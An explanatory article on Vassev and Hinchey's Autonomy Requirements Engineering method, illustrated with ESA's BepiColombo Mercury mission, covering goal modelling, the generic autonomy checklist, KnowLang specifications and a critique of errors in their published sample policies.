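# Vassev and Hinchey's Autonomy Requirements Engineering for space missions

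## Autonomy requirements and the BepiColombo mission

Autonomy Requirements Engineering (ARE) is a procedure for working out, before a spacecraft is built, what it must be able to do without human control, and for writing those requirements in a formal language. Emil Vassev and Mike Hinchey developed it at Lero, the Irish software research centre, in a joint project with the European Space Agency (ESA). Their worked example is BepiColombo, a European and Japanese mission to Mercury. They published the procedure in several papers in 2013 and in a book, *Autonomy Requirements Engineering for Space Missions* (2014).

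An autonomy requirement is something a system must be able to do, know or withstand to pursue its goals with no human in control. For example, the BepiColombo spacecraft must detect high solar irradiation by itself and then shade its instruments or switch them off.

### Requirements for a system that adapts

Requirements engineering is the part of software development that comes before design. Engineers first find out what a system has to do and within what limits (elicitation), then record this precisely enough for other people to build from it (specification). In *Autonomy Requirements Engineering*, Vassev and Hinchey (2013) start from the usual division between functional and non-functional requirements. Functional requirements define what the system does. Non-functional requirements define its qualities, such as performance, and the constraints under which it has to work. For a spacecraft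 camera, taking a picture on command would be a functional requirement, and taking it within two seconds on a fixed power budget would be a non-functional one.

That division works well when engineers can foresee what the system will do. A self-adaptive system changes its own behaviour or structure while it runs, so that it can still reach its objectives when its surroundings change or its parts fail. For such systems, Vassev and Hinchey also ask which adaptations are possible, under what constraints, and how the system carries them out.

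A spacecraft that meets stronger sunlight than its instruments tolerate might shade them, cut their power or move somewhere safer. Fuel and the orbit that the mission needs limit its ability to move. Each response requires a sensor to detect the sunlight, software to choose what to do, and shades, switches or thrusters to carry it out. Specifying these components comes close to design, which requirements engineers normally try to leave for later. Vassev and Hinchey accept this and describe the output of ARE as a precursor to the design of autonomic features, which let a system manage itself.

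ARE combines goal-oriented requirements engineering (GORE), which derives requirements from an explicit model of a system's goals, with the generic autonomy requirements (GAR), a checklist of nine kinds of autonomy requirement. The method uses a formal language, KnowLang, to record the resulting requirements.

### From ASSL to the 2014 book

Vassev and Hinchey came to autonomy requirements from formal methods, the branch of computer science that describes software in mathematically precise notations so that tools can check it. Hinchey had earlier directed NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory at the Goddard Space Flight Center. By 2010 both worked for Lero, Vassev at University College Dublin and Hinchey at the University of Limerick. Their main tool was then the Autonomic System Specification Language (ASSL).

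*Developing Experimental Models for NASA Missions with ASSL* (Vassev and Hinchey, 2010) explains how ASSL works. A developer describes a self-managing system on three tiers: the rules for the whole system, the protocol its members use to communicate, and the behaviour of each member. The main part of a description is a set of policies. Each policy specifies situations, the events that begin and end them, and the actions each situation calls for. The ASSL tools check the description and generate Java code from it, which the developer can run as a prototype in simulation.

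Vassev and Hinchey tried ASSL on two NASA missions. The Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm (ANTS) was a concept for exploring the asteroid belt with many very small spacecraft, divided into rulers, messengers and workers. For ANTS, they modelled how the swarm could configure, heal and schedule itself. In one self-protection policy, a private message triggers a security check, which cannot end until the spacecraft has examined the sender's certificate. For the Voyager probes, they modelled image processing. Neither model was going to be used in flight, since ANTS was only a concept and the Voyagers had left Earth in 1977. The simulations could show that a policy ran as specified and could expose flaws in it, but they did not test it under flight conditions.

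Vassev and Hinchey acknowledge that ASSL's consistency checker could find syntax errors, type errors and ambiguous definitions, but not logical errors. It therefore could not establish safety properties such as freedom from deadlock, in which parts of a system wait for one another forever. To address this, they were developing a model checker, a tool that searches the states a system can reach. They expected the number of states to grow too fast for the tool to handle large specifications, and planned to supplement it with testing.

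Once someone had decided that a mission needed a policy, a developer could specify it precisely in ASSL. ARE addresses the earlier problem of finding out which policies a mission needs. Funding came from a contract with ESTEC, ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands, from Science Foundation Ireland, and from Autonomic Service-Component Ensembles (ASCENS), a European Union research project. At an ESA event in December 2013, Vassev (2013) presented the work as part of an ESA project called MTOBSE and described BepiColombo as its proof of concept. In an article for Engineers Ireland, Vassev and Hinchey report that they were also using ARE to capture the autonomy requirements of the ASCENS case studies.

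The 2013 papers cover different parts of the approach. One adapts the checklist of generic requirements to different classes of space mission. *Autonomy requirements engineering: a case study on the Bepicolombo mission* describes how the requirements are derived. The conference paper that poses the three questions focuses on recording the requirements formally, and a three-page article in the magazine *IEEE Computer* introduced the approach to a wider readership.

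Springer published the book as an e-book on 27 August 2014 and in hardcover on 9 September. It has five chapters and 250 pages and belongs to the series NASA Monographs in Systems and Software Engineering, although the project was ESA's. According to the publisher's description, Vassev and Hinchey want to help software engineers "properly elicit, express, verify, and validate autonomy requirements". Verifying means checking that a product meets its specification, while validating means checking that the specification describes what people need. The book covers the state of the art in software engineering for aerospace, then autonomy requirements for ESA systems, ARE itself, and verification and validation. It also covers the cognitive capabilities of unmanned systems and includes an ASSL specification of Voyager's image processing and a KnowLang specification of BepiColombo, so readers can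 compare the older language with the newer one.

### BepiColombo as the authors knew it

BepiColombo is a mission to study Mercury with two orbiters. Vassev and Hinchey say its tasks include mapping the whole planet at different wavelengths to chart its minerals and chemical elements, and taking measurements to determine whether the interior is molten and how the magnetic field arises. ESA's Mercury Planetary Orbiter (MPO) carries eleven instruments at low altitude and keeps them pointed at the surface. Japan's Mercury Magnetospheric Orbiter (MMO), now called Mio, spins for stability in a more elongated orbit and carries five experiments, mostly on fields, waves and particles.

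The orbiters made the journey as one stack. Beneath them sat a transfer module with electric thrusters for the long cruise. Once the stack drops it, the two orbiters, still joined, form the composite module. (The 2013 paper sometimes uses "transfer module" for the whole stack. ESA uses it for the propulsion stage alone.)

Vassev and Hinchey worked from a plan in which BepiColombo would leave Earth in 2015 and cruise for six years, steered by solar-electric propulsion and the gravity of the Moon, Venus and Mercury. It would arrive in January 2022. Near Mercury, the transfer module would separate, and the composite module would use its rocket engines to enter a polar orbit. Once it reached the orbit intended for MMO, the two spacecraft would separate and MPO would descend to a lower orbit. Observations would then last at least one Earth year.

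BepiColombo was to enter orbit around Mercury by weak stability boundary capture. A probe using this method arrives so slowly that the planet's gravity can almost hold it unaided, so it avoids the long, hard braking burn that a conventional probe needs after arriving at high speed. ESA's *Mission Operations*, an account of the flight plan from 2021, describes six Mercury flybys that lower the relative speed to 1.84 kilometres per second and four final periods of electric thrust that reduce it further. The composite then drifts into the region where Mercury's gravity dominates, and a small manoeuvre leaves it in a long ellipse of roughly 674 by 178,000 kilometres. Further burns shrink the ellipse to MMO's orbit and, after MMO separates, to MPO's.

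The mission ran much later than planned. An Ariane 5 rocket launched BepiColombo on 20 October 2018, and the spacecraft entered orbit around Mercury on 21 November 2026, according to ESA's *BepiColombo safely in Mercury orbit despite unexpected challenge*. Events followed the planned order, except for the Moon's part in the cruise.

The hardware in the case study matches the real spacecraft less well. Vassev and Hinchey give each orbiter both an electric and a chemical propulsion module, and they have MMO's engines carry the composite into orbit. They also write that MMO has no orbit control functions, which seems to contradict this. *GNC Operations for the BepiColombo Mission to Mercury* (Steiger, Altay and colleagues, 2019), written by engineers from ESA, Airbus and Terma who worked on the mission's guidance, navigation and control, describes MMO as a passive passenger during the cruise.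 MPO's computer controls the stack and the transfer module supplies the thrust. In ESA's flight plan, MPO performs the capture manoeuvre. Any requirement that ARE derives for MMO's engines can therefore illustrate the procedure, but it could not have been applied to the real spacecraft as written.

### Why the spacecraft cannot wait for Earth

Distance is the most obvious reason for autonomy. According to ESA, BepiColombo's greatest distance from Earth during its cruise is 1.6 times that between Earth and the Sun. A radio signal takes about 13 minutes to travel that far, so even if a controller responds to a fault immediately, the command reaches the spacecraft about 27 minutes after the fault occurred.

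In practice the wait can be much longer. ESA's *BepiColombo begins Mercury arrival with MTM separation success* (2026) describes the transfer module's separation on 3 September 2026, at a distance of 200 million kilometres, or about 11 light-minutes. Controllers expected the separation at 14:00. At 14:20 a shift in the radio frequency suggested that it had happened, but they received confirmation only at 15:49. Most of the delay came from the remaining stack's planned entry into safe mode, rather than from signal travel time. In this protective state, a spacecraft stops all non-essential activity and waits for its controllers. The stack had to turn and reconfigure itself before it could report.

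Other gaps in communication are also planned. While the electric thrusters fire, the trajectory determines which way the stack points, and Steiger and colleagues explain that its two steerable antennas may then both lack a clear line to Earth. Controllers learn how the firing went only afterwards, from recorded data. In the first long period of thrust, from December 2018 to March 2019, the steerable antennas were unusable for this reason for more than two weeks. Controllers could still pick up a bare carrier signal from a weaker antenna, which showed that the spacecraft was still in its thrusting mode, but only because Earth was near. Three times during those months, the onboard software unexpectedly stopped the thrust and returned to its normal mode until controllers restarted the firing. They attributed the stops to fault detection that triggered too early. Communications also degrade whenever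 the Sun is close to the line between the spacecraft and Earth.

The heat at Mercury makes delay dangerous. Sunlight there is 11 times as intense as at Earth (ESA, 2019), and the planet's hot surface also radiates heat, so MPO's outer surfaces may reach 450°C. MPO has to keep its radiator facing cold space, away from both the Sun and the planet, and tilt its solar arrays by up to 70 degrees so that they do not overheat. A loss of attitude control that would be a nuisance elsewhere can destroy equipment at Mercury. The designers considered even the short gap while the main computer restarts too long, so they added a second computer solely to cover it. Steiger and colleagues report that this computer begins firing thrusters within about three seconds and holds the spacecraft steady for about seven minutes before handing back control.

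Safe mode is harder to arrange at Mercury. On many deep-space missions, a spacecraft in trouble can follow a simple rule, such as turning its solar panels to the Sun, but doing so there could ruin the panels. BepiColombo carries more than 4,000 stored parameters that specify how it should point in an emergency, and controllers must keep them up to date.

These are all forms of autonomy, but humans have worked out nearly every response beforehand. Wander and Förstner (2018), in *Simulation for goal-based mission continuation on-board interplanetary spacecraft*, use a scale from the European space standards that distinguishes such prepared responses from planning on board. At level E1, controllers on the ground run the mission in real time. At E2 the spacecraft executes a stored timetable, and at E3 it reacts to events by running prepared procedures. At E4 it plans and replans from its goals.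 A parallel scale covers failures. At F1 the spacecraft only makes itself safe, and at F2 it then resumes normal work.

On that scale, BepiColombo's separations belong at E3 because they run from prepared onboard procedures. Wander and Förstner, who also use BepiColombo as their case study, argue for E4 and F2 because faults can lead to lost science. The nominal scientific mission lasts one year, after decades of development and seven years of flight, and a spacecraft in safe mode can spend weeks of that year waiting for people on Earth to resolve a fault. ARE is aimed at the same end of the scale. Vassev and Hinchey want a spacecraft to have alternative objectives ready when something threatens its original goal, and engineers have to work out those alternatives before launch.

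## Deriving the requirements from mission goals

Before writing anything in a formal language, an engineer using ARE models the mission's goals, adapts the checklist to the type of mission, combines the two into self-* objectives, and describes how the spacecraft could meet each objective. A self-* (read "self-star") objective is a goal that the system pursues by itself to support or replace a mission goal under threat. Vassev and Hinchey demonstrate the first three steps on BepiColombo's goal of placing both orbiters in their working orbits around Mercury.

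### Modelling the goals

GORE adds an early phase to requirements engineering, in which engineers ask what the stakeholders want, who or what takes part in achieving it, and what alternative ways there are to achieve it. This phase produces a goals model, which for BepiColombo covers the mission's objectives, the environment, the problems in that environment, the immediate targets and the constraints.

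Some goals are easy to find because the mission's backers have stated them. Vassev (2015), in *Requirements Engineering for Self-Adaptive Systems with ARE and KnowLang*, also suggests searching the early documents for words that express intention. To find the unstated goals, the engineer lists known problems and negates each one. For example, "the instruments overheat near Mercury" would become "the instruments stay within their temperature limits near Mercury".

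Once the stakeholders have confirmed a first set of goals, the engineer asks how to reach each goal, which yields more detailed goals, and why it is wanted, which yields more general ones. For example, orbit placement serves the more general goal of observing for at least one Earth year, and its more detailed goals include dropping the transfer module, being captured by Mercury, releasing MMO and lowering MPO. Obstacles to reaching goals and conflicts between them suggest further goals, some of which may become self-* objectives.

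Not every problem calls for autonomy, however. In *Low-Thrust Approach and Gravitational Capture at Mercury*, Jehn, Campagnola and colleagues treat the one chemical burn on which a conventional arrival depends as a single point of failure. Negating that problem gives the goal that one failed burn must not lose the mission. Their solution was weak capture, which uses the Sun's gravity and required no new decision-making on board. For each problem, the engineer has to judge whether the spacecraft should deal with it in flight or a different trajectory or hardware would remove it.

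ARE records each goal in plain language, with a rationale, actors and targets. Actors are whatever takes part in reaching the goal, including natural bodies. The entry for orbit placement amounts to this:

- **Goal:** MPO and MMO must both be in orbit around Mercury for the mission to fulfil its objectives.
- **Rationale:** the planned sequence of separation, weak capture, release of MMO and descent of MPO, followed by the observations.
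- **Actors:** the transfer module, the composite module, MPO, MMO, the electric and chemical rocket engines, Mercury, the Sun and the base on Earth.
- **Targets:** MPO's orbit and MMO's orbit.

Diagrams then show how the goals depend on one another. Vassev and Hinchey do not rank the actors, but they suggest that a fuller analysis could separate main actors from supporting and offstage ones.

An entry like this is only as complete as the mission description it is based on. In ESA's *Mercury Transfer Module separation* (2018), MPO ejects MMO and then discards a sunshield before continuing to its own orbit. Vassev and Hinchey's entry does not mention the sunshield, and none of the requirements they derive for orbit placement covers releasing it. A goals model can help an engineer notice a missing step, but someone has to know the spacecraft well enough to look for it.

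### Fitting the checklist to the mission

GAR has nine categories. Autonomicity covers the self-* objectives, and the other eight cover what the system needs in order to pursue them. The table defines each category, with examples from Vassev and Hinchey's requirements for orbit placement.

| Category | Meaning | Examples for orbit placement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomicity | Goals the system pursues by itself | Achieving capture, avoiding harm from sunlight |
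| Knowledge | Structured information and the algorithms that work on it | The two target orbits, the gravity of Mercury and the Sun, the radiation each instrument tolerates |
| Awareness | What the system can infer from its knowledge and monitoring | Whether Mercury has captured it, how fast it is moving, where it is on its trajectory |
| Monitoring | Collecting raw data from sensors or events | Radiation near Mercury, the progress and feasibility of planned operations |
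| Adaptability | The ability to change behaviour or structure | Adjusting a low-thrust trajectory after a disturbance |
| Dynamicity | The technical means to make a change while running | Changing communication links or the procedure for following a trajectory |
| Robustness | Coping with errors during execution | Tolerating sunlight, large temperature changes, trajectory disturbances and lost communication |
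| Resilience | Recovering from unanticipated disruptions | Tolerating changes in the magnetic field |
| Mobility | What moves, both in the design and in operation | Manoeuvres to avoid disturbances of the orbit |

The categories overlap. A disturbed trajectory comes up under adaptability, robustness and mobility, so the engineer has to ask whether the spacecraft can replan its path, whether it keeps working in the meantime and which manoeuvres it can make. This repetition is useful if each category prompts a different question. Resilience is harder to fill in because it concerns unanticipated disruptions, and any disruption an engineer can list, such as "magnetic field changes", has already been anticipated.

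The generic categories are too broad to yield requirements directly, so Vassev and Hinchey prepared a version for each class of space mission. They introduced these in *On the autonomy requirements for space missions* (2014), which they describe as initial results. Each version comes with its own starting set of self-* objectives. For satellites that observe Earth from low polar orbits, Vassev and Hinchey, in *Engineering requirements for unmanned space exploration*, list four:

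- **Self-orbit:** reach the target orbit and adapt to disturbances.
- **Self-protection:** detect radiation and move out of it.
- **Self-scheduling:** choose the next task.
- **Self-reparation:** replan operations after a failure or a loss of performance.

For orbit placement, Vassev and Hinchey classify BepiColombo as an interplanetary mission using low-thrust trajectories. Such missions often combine planetary flybys with ion engines, which push gently for long periods. This class provides objectives such as determining a steering law, a rule for where to point the thrust over time. The requirements derived for orbit placement include no equivalent of self-reparation, although a spacecraft at Mercury can break down just as a satellite near Earth can. The choice of mission class therefore affects which hazards an engineer is prompted to consider.

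The low-thrust class describes BepiColombo's cruise better than its arrival. According to ESA's *Getting to Mercury*, the approach phase begins only after the last period of electric thrust. TU Braunschweig (2026) reports that the ion engines shut down permanently in June 2026, five months before the spacecraft reached orbit. Even in Vassev and Hinchey's plan, the spacecraft drops the transfer module's electric propulsion before capture, then relies mainly on chemical engines.

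Some of the low-thrust requirements still make sense, since weak capture needs only small manoeuvres and the spacecraft has to point its thrusters correctly. But the burn at Mercury was due to last 37 minutes, as Parsonson (2026) reports in *BepiColombo Enters Orbit Around Mercury Despite "Software Glitch"*, whereas electric thrust during the cruise could continue for months. A short burn leaves much less time to notice and correct an error. A checklist for short chemical burns would probably have to cover what happens if the engine stops early.

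Engineers can more easily tell when a checklist entry doesn't fit their mission if the checklist gives the reason for it. For example, keynote slides on autonomy in ESA missions, published by the Council of European Aerospace Societies (CEAS, 2026), give short reaction time as the reason for autonomy in collision avoidance in low Earth orbit. They then list the functions required, which are autonomous navigation, replanning and avoidance manoeuvres. An engineer whose mission has hours to react can see that the entry may not apply.

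### Combining goals and checklist

The engineer now takes each mission goal, goes through the self-* objectives for that class of mission and decides which ones apply, to which spacecraft and with what target. For orbit placement, Vassev and Hinchey arrive at seven kinds of objective with 15 variants in all:

- **Self-jettison** (2 variants): release the transfer module's electric propulsion unit once the stack has the right orientation, and release MMO once the composite module is in polar orbit.
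- **Self-capture** (1): determine a steering law and use low thrust to achieve capture.
- **Self-escape** (1): obtain a procedure for leaving Mercury and use it if necessary.
- **Self-low-thrust-trajectory** (2): steer the composite module into polar orbit, and steer MPO into its own orbit.
- **Self-protection** (4): respond to high solar irradiation.
- **Self-thermal-control** (2): keep the equipment and structure of MMO and MPO within their temperature ranges.
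- **Self-scheduling** (3): choose the next task, such as releasing a module, starting or stopping engines, spinning up or moving with thrusters.

They spell out the self-protection variants individually:

| Variant | What the spacecraft must do by itself | Actors | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-protection 1 | The composite module detects high solar irradiation and protects its electronics and instruments, if need be by shading them or turning them off | Composite module, the Sun, base on Earth, radiation, shades, power system | Electronics and instruments |
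| Self-protection 2 | The composite module detects high solar irradiation and moves away, if possible, with chemical propulsion | Composite module, chemical propulsion module, Mercury, the Sun, base on Earth, solar irradiation | A safe position around Mercury |
| Self-protection 3 | MPO detects high solar irradiation and protects its electronics and instruments in the same ways | MPO, the Sun, base on Earth, solar irradiation, shades, power system | Electronics and instruments |
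| Self-protection 4 | MPO detects high solar irradiation and moves away, if possible, with chemical propulsion | MPO, chemical propulsion module, Mercury, the Sun, base on Earth, solar irradiation | A safe position around Mercury |

The requirement behind these four variants allowed the spacecraft to escape using electric propulsion, chemical propulsion or both. The finished variants keep only chemical propulsion, presumably because the electric unit is gone by then. The engineer has to make corrections like this at this stage.

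Other decisions remain open. The base on Earth is an actor in all four variants, but its role could range from receiving a report afterwards to approving the response. The phrase "if possible" also covers a difficult choice, since moving away from strong sunlight may use fuel the spacecraft needs to reach its orbit. Vassev addresses this kind of conflict in a case study of Science Clouds, a platform on which universities and individuals pool their computers. In it, each self-* objective inherits the targets of the goal it assists. For BepiColombo, that rule would require an escape manoeuvre to keep the two planned orbits within reach. Someone would still have to calculate whether any safe position meets that requirement.

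The Science Clouds case also gives an idea of how much the adapted checklist can leave out. Vassev derived nine self-* objectives from the checklist and divided them among three system goals, because not every objective was relevant to every goal. He then derived four more from the constraints in the service level agreement, the contract that sets conditions for running an application. One of them keeps the communication delay at the level an application requires. Almost a third of the 13 objectives thus came from constraints specific to the system. For BepiColombo, such constraints would include limits on fuel, pointing and temperature, which the engineer has to get from the spacecraft's designers.

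A hazard can also be missing from both the checklist and the constraints. The burn that put BepiColombo into orbit ended early and the spacecraft went into safe mode, a problem ESA traced to a software glitch. It was nevertheless in a stable orbit, and the separation of the two orbiters remained on schedule for 9 December. The weak-capture trajectory probably helped, since Jehn and colleagues had proposed it so that the mission would not depend on a single burn.

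None of the seven kinds of objective for orbit placement mentions faulty software or an interrupted burn. The requirement to adapt the trajectory to disturbances might cover the resulting orbit, but it does not cover the fault that caused it. Such a fault could have fit in two parts of GAR. Its general description of autonomicity gives self-healing as an example, and it defines robustness as coping with errors during execution. But engineers have to identify the hazards in each category themselves, and under robustness Vassev and Hinchey listed sunlight, temperature, trajectory disturbances and lost communication, none of which is an error in the spacecraft's own software.

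### Describing how to meet an objective

A self-* objective specifies what the spacecraft must achieve, but not how. In the last step before formal specification, the engineer can add a scenario, which describes the conditions and the sequence of actions that would meet the objective. Vassev calls the objective and its scenario together a requirements chunk. One objective can have several scenarios and therefore appear in several chunks.

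The following chunk is an illustration and does not come from Vassev and Hinchey's papers. It uses Vassev's template and the first self-protection variant:

- **Name and rationale:** Self-protection 1. The composite module detects high solar irradiation and protects its electronics and instruments.
- **Assisted goal:** Orbit placement.
- **Actors:** Composite module, the Sun, base on Earth, radiation, shades, power system.
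- **Targets:** Electronics and instruments.
- **Scenario:** The sensors measure more radiation than the instruments tolerate. The composite module closes the shades and turns off any exposed equipment that it does not need for orbit placement. It keeps its computer, attitude control and propulsion running, and continues any burn already under way. When the radiation has stayed below the limit for a set time, it restores the equipment and reports to Earth.

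To write the scenario, the engineer has to make decisions that the objective leaves open. If the scenario turns off electronics, the engineer must specify which ones, because the spacecraft cannot finish a burn without its computer. The engineer also has to choose the radiation limit and the waiting time, though not necessarily at this stage. Vassev's scenarios often leave such values open. In one, a Science Clouds instance may shut down after being idle for "a certain interval of time". If a scenario needs a function that the system does not yet have, the objective justifies developing it.

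Vassev links chunks in three ways. An AND link joins chunks that are needed together to achieve a main goal. Orbit placement, for example, would require capture, the release of MMO and MPO's descent. The link does not specify their order, so the scenarios have to state that MMO separates only after the composite module has reached MMO's orbit. An OR link joins alternative ways of meeting the same goal, such as shading the instruments or moving the spacecraft. A refinement link connects a general chunk to more detailed ones. "Protect the instruments" could be refined into a separate chunk for each instrument, with its own radiation limit.

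The engineer still has to check that alternatives joined by an OR link can fail independently. For example, shading the instruments and moving away from the Sun both begin with detecting high irradiation. If they rely on the same sensor and it fails, the spacecraft loses both defences.

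## Writing the requirements in KnowLang

The objectives and scenarios are still in plain English, which a spacecraft's software cannot act on. ARE's next step is to rewrite them in KnowLang so that an onboard program, the KnowLang Reasoner, can use them to choose actions. Vassev, Hinchey and colleagues (2011) set out the first model of the language in *Requirements and Initial Model for KnowLang*. They intended it for groups of self-managing software components that work together.

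Vassev and Hinchey published a sample of the BepiColombo specification that covers MMO, the Japanese orbiter. They call it partial because the full specification was too large for a conference paper.

### From sensor readings to actions

A KnowLang specification begins with an ontology, a structured vocabulary of the things the spacecraft has to reason about. In MMO's ontology, a tank is a kind of part and a part is a kind of entity. Each entry, called a concept, can have properties, functions, states and a link to its program code. The electric propulsion module, for example, has 200 solar cells, a gas tank, an engine and control software as its properties. Its functions are to start, stop, go forward and reverse.

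Metrics connect this vocabulary to the sensors. A software driver reads a sensor, and the metric gives the reading a name that the reasoner can use. A state is a true-or-false expression about the system or its surroundings. It can draw on metrics, on other states, or on what the spacecraft is doing or did last. This line defines one of MMO's states:

`STATE InHighIrradiation { MMO..Metric.OutsideRadiation.VALUE > 50 }`

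The state is true whenever the outside radiation reading exceeds 50. The two dots make the reasoner search the ontology for the name, as Hinchey and Vassev (2023) explain in *KnowLang*, a later account of the language.

Engineers define goals and situations in terms of states. A goal specifies the state that the spacecraft should reach. A situation specifies a state in which the spacecraft may need to act and lists the actions possible there. A policy specifies what to do in a situation to reach a goal.

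MMO's arrival at Mercury is the simplest case in the sample. When the metric for altitude equals 0.39, the state "arrived at Mercury" becomes true and the situation of the same name takes effect. MMO can then go to its polar orbit, wait for instructions or schedule a new task. The policy for this situation has no further conditions and always sends MMO to the polar orbit.

Most of GAR's categories have an obvious place in this scheme. The ontology holds the knowledge requirements, metrics cover monitoring, states and situations support awareness, and goals and policies express the self-* objectives. For robustness and resilience, Vassev and Hinchey propose soft goals, which have no clear-cut test of success and can only be met well enough. "Robust to communication losses" would become a soft goal of reducing such losses and coping with them. The engineer would set the acceptable degree of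 satisfaction through probabilities or policy conditions. Mobility, dynamicity and adaptability would need a higher degree, and adaptability might even be an ordinary goal. But the sample includes no soft goal, so it doesn't show how to choose a degree or how the reasoner would test it.

### Goals, situations and policies

Vassev defines these terms formally in the 2015 article. In his notation, angle brackets enclose the parts of a structure and square brackets mark the optional ones. The basic unit is the state:

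`s := be(O)`

Here `be(O)` is a Boolean (true-or-false) expression over the ontology `O`. A goal is a transition between states:

`g := ⟨⇒ s′⟩ | ⟨s ⇒ s′⟩`

The arrow means "move to", the vertical bar means "or", and `s′` is the state to reach. The second form is stricter because it adds a state `s` that the system has to leave. MMO's orbit placement goal has this second form, in which the system leaves "in orbit placement" and reaches "at polar orbit".

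A situation has up to four parts:

`si := ⟨s, A←si, [E←si], Asi⟩`

- `s` is the current state.
- `A←si` is the history of actions that led to it.
- `E←si` is the optional history of events that led to it.
- `Asi` is the set of actions possible from it.

With the action history, an engineer can distinguish high radiation that MMO has just encountered from high radiation that persists after a failed attempt to escape. The published situation for arrival contains only a state and possible actions, although the definition does not make the history optional. Perhaps the reasoner supplies the history, since it keeps a record of executed actions.

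A policy brings everything together:

`π := ⟨g, Siπ, [Rπ], Nπ, Aπ, map(Nπ, Aπ, [Z])⟩`

- `g` is the goal that the policy serves.
- `Siπ` is the set of situations that may trigger it.
- `Rπ` is an optional set of relations between those situations and the policy, which can carry probabilities.
- `Nπ` is a set of conditions, each a Boolean expression over the ontology.
- `Aπ` is the set of actions the policy can use.
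- `map(Nπ, Aπ, [Z])` assigns actions to conditions, with optional probabilities `Z`.

A situation activates a policy, and conditions then determine which of the policy's actions are available. For example, high radiation could activate a single policy that responds differently to moderate and extreme readings.

### How the reasoner chooses

The reasoner runs on the spacecraft like any other software component. Other programs query its knowledge with ASK operators and update it with TELL operators. On request, it returns a chain of actions for the spacecraft to carry out.

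Designers can attach probabilities to the choice of a policy in a given situation and to the choice of actions within a policy. In his Science Clouds example, Vassev gives 0.5 to a policy that moves work off an overloaded machine and 0.4 to one that slows or stops the application. He explains that the system begins with the first policy because its number is higher. The numbers are therefore used like scores for ranking the options, and these two do not add up to 1. If the transfer keeps failing, perhaps because a communication link is broken, the reasoner shifts probability towards the second policy.

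Hinchey and Vassev illustrate the same process with a robot that carries items from one point to another. The robot tries route one first because it is shorter. If that route is blocked, it turns back and takes route two. The reasoner then lowers its rating of route one and, if the second trip succeeds, raises its rating of route two. If route one stays blocked, the robot eventually tries route two first. Vassev gives the direction of these changes but no formula, so it is unclear how many failures would reverse a preference of 0.5 over 0.4.

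This kind of learning suits a robot that repeats the same trip. MMO arrives at Mercury only once, and when it first meets dangerous radiation there, it has no experience of its own and would have to rely on its designers' initial numbers.

Designers can also use the `GENERATE_NEXT_ACTIONS` operator to let the reasoner compose a response. A reward function scores each possible action based on the current state, the states the action could lead to, and the goals. It uses past experience and a discrete-time Markov chain to estimate the chance of reaching each of those states. In such a chain, a system moves from state to state in steps, and the odds of each step depend only on the current state.

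The operator then looks for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward, even if the first action does not score best on its own. For instance, turning the spacecraft might achieve nothing by itself but make a later manoeuvre possible. The reasoner can select only from actions that engineers have already defined, so it can find new combinations of them but cannot give the spacecraft new abilities.

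### The self-protection policy

MMO's policy for high radiation combines fixed responses with generated ones. The situation that triggers the policy presumably takes effect when the reading exceeds 50, the threshold for "in high irradiation".

| Radiation reading | Response | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50 and below 90 | Shade the instruments and turn off electronics | None specified |
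| 90 or above | Move the spacecraft up | 0.5 |
| 90 or above | Move the spacecraft down | 0.4 |
| 90 or above | Let the reasoner generate actions | 0.1 |

If the reading rises from 40 to 70, the state "in high irradiation" becomes true and triggers the policy. Because 70 is below 90, only the first response applies, so MMO shades its instruments and turns off electronics.

At a reading of 95, the other three responses apply. If the reasoner picks the one with the highest number, as in the Science Clouds example, MMO moves up. Moving down becomes the first choice only after enough failures have lowered the rating of moving up. Under this rule, the reasoner would compose its own response, rated 0.1, only once that rating was higher than both others, not one time in ten.

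The policy doesn't include shading at a radiation reading of 95, so it omits the most direct protection against the stronger hazard. If the radiation has climbed gradually, MMO has probably closed its shades already. But if the reading jumps from 40 to 95, the instruments stay exposed while the spacecraft manoeuvres, unless the reasoner generates the shading action itself. Removing the upper limit of 90 from the first response would fix this, provided the reasoner could carry out two responses at once.

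Vassev and Hinchey do not explain how they chose 50, 90 or the probabilities. Vassev's cloud example has the same probabilities, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, for slowing an application, stopping it and generating actions. The numbers are probably placeholders for a designer's estimates.

### Errors in names and states

The sample was meant to demonstrate the language, not to be used on a spacecraft. A close reading of the code revealed the errors described below, which Vassev and Hinchey do not discuss. The full specification may supply some of the missing pieces. A simulation would probably have exposed several of the errors. Insaurralde and Vassev (2015) did simulate self-regulation in BepiColombo's orbiters, in *Autonomic Computing Software for Autonomous Space Vehicles*, but they specified it in the older language, ASSL, and left KnowLang for later work.

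A type checker, which confirms that each name refers to something of the right kind, would catch the simplest errors:

- The arrival policy serves a goal called `MMOOrbit_Placement_Done`, but the sample declares `MMOOrbit_Placement`.
- The self-protection policy lists `CoverInstruments` among its actions and then calls `ShadeInstruments`.
- The state for high irradiation reads a metric called `OutsideRadiation`, while the policy's conditions read `SolarRadiation`, which the sample never declares.
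- The electric module's control software has the misspelt type `Control_Softare`.

The missing metric might exist in the full specification, but if it refers to a second sensor, one reading could trigger the policy while another determines the response. The mismatch between covering and shading is an error either way, because a policy can map conditions only to its own actions.

Hinchey and Vassev write that a tool could also check whether a policy's goal departs from the state of the situation that triggers the policy. MMO's arrival policy fails this check. Its situation has the state "arrived at Mercury", but its goal departs from "in orbit placement". A separate goal covers the step between the two states, but the sample has no policy for that goal and no condition for "in orbit placement".

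Other mistakes would pass a type checker because the names are valid. In both propulsion modules, the code makes "forwarding" and "reversing" true only while the module performs its *forward* action, so neither is true when it reverses. (Vassev and Hinchey make the opposite mistake in their explanation, where "forwarding" is true during the reverse function.) In the chemical module, "started" is true if the last action was to stop, and "stopped" is true if it was to start. The electric module defines both correctly.

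A model checker could find such errors, but only if an engineer gave it rules to check. One rule might be that a module never goes forward and backward at once, and another that "started" is true after a successful start.

The arrival test is harder to check. It requires a reading of exactly 0.39, so if a sensor reported 0.391 and then 0.389, MMO would never register its arrival. A model checker would miss this problem if its simplified model of the sensor included 0.39 as one of the steps. A range of acceptable values would be safer.

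### Whether MMO can reach the self-protection goal

The policy's goal is met only when MMO is in polar orbit and not in high irradiation. Suppose MMO has just moved into polar orbit when the radiation reading rises to 70. It closes its shades and turns off electronics. The instruments may now be safe, but the metric measures radiation outside the spacecraft, which the shades do not reduce. The reading is still 70, so MMO cannot reach the goal until the radiation falls by itself.

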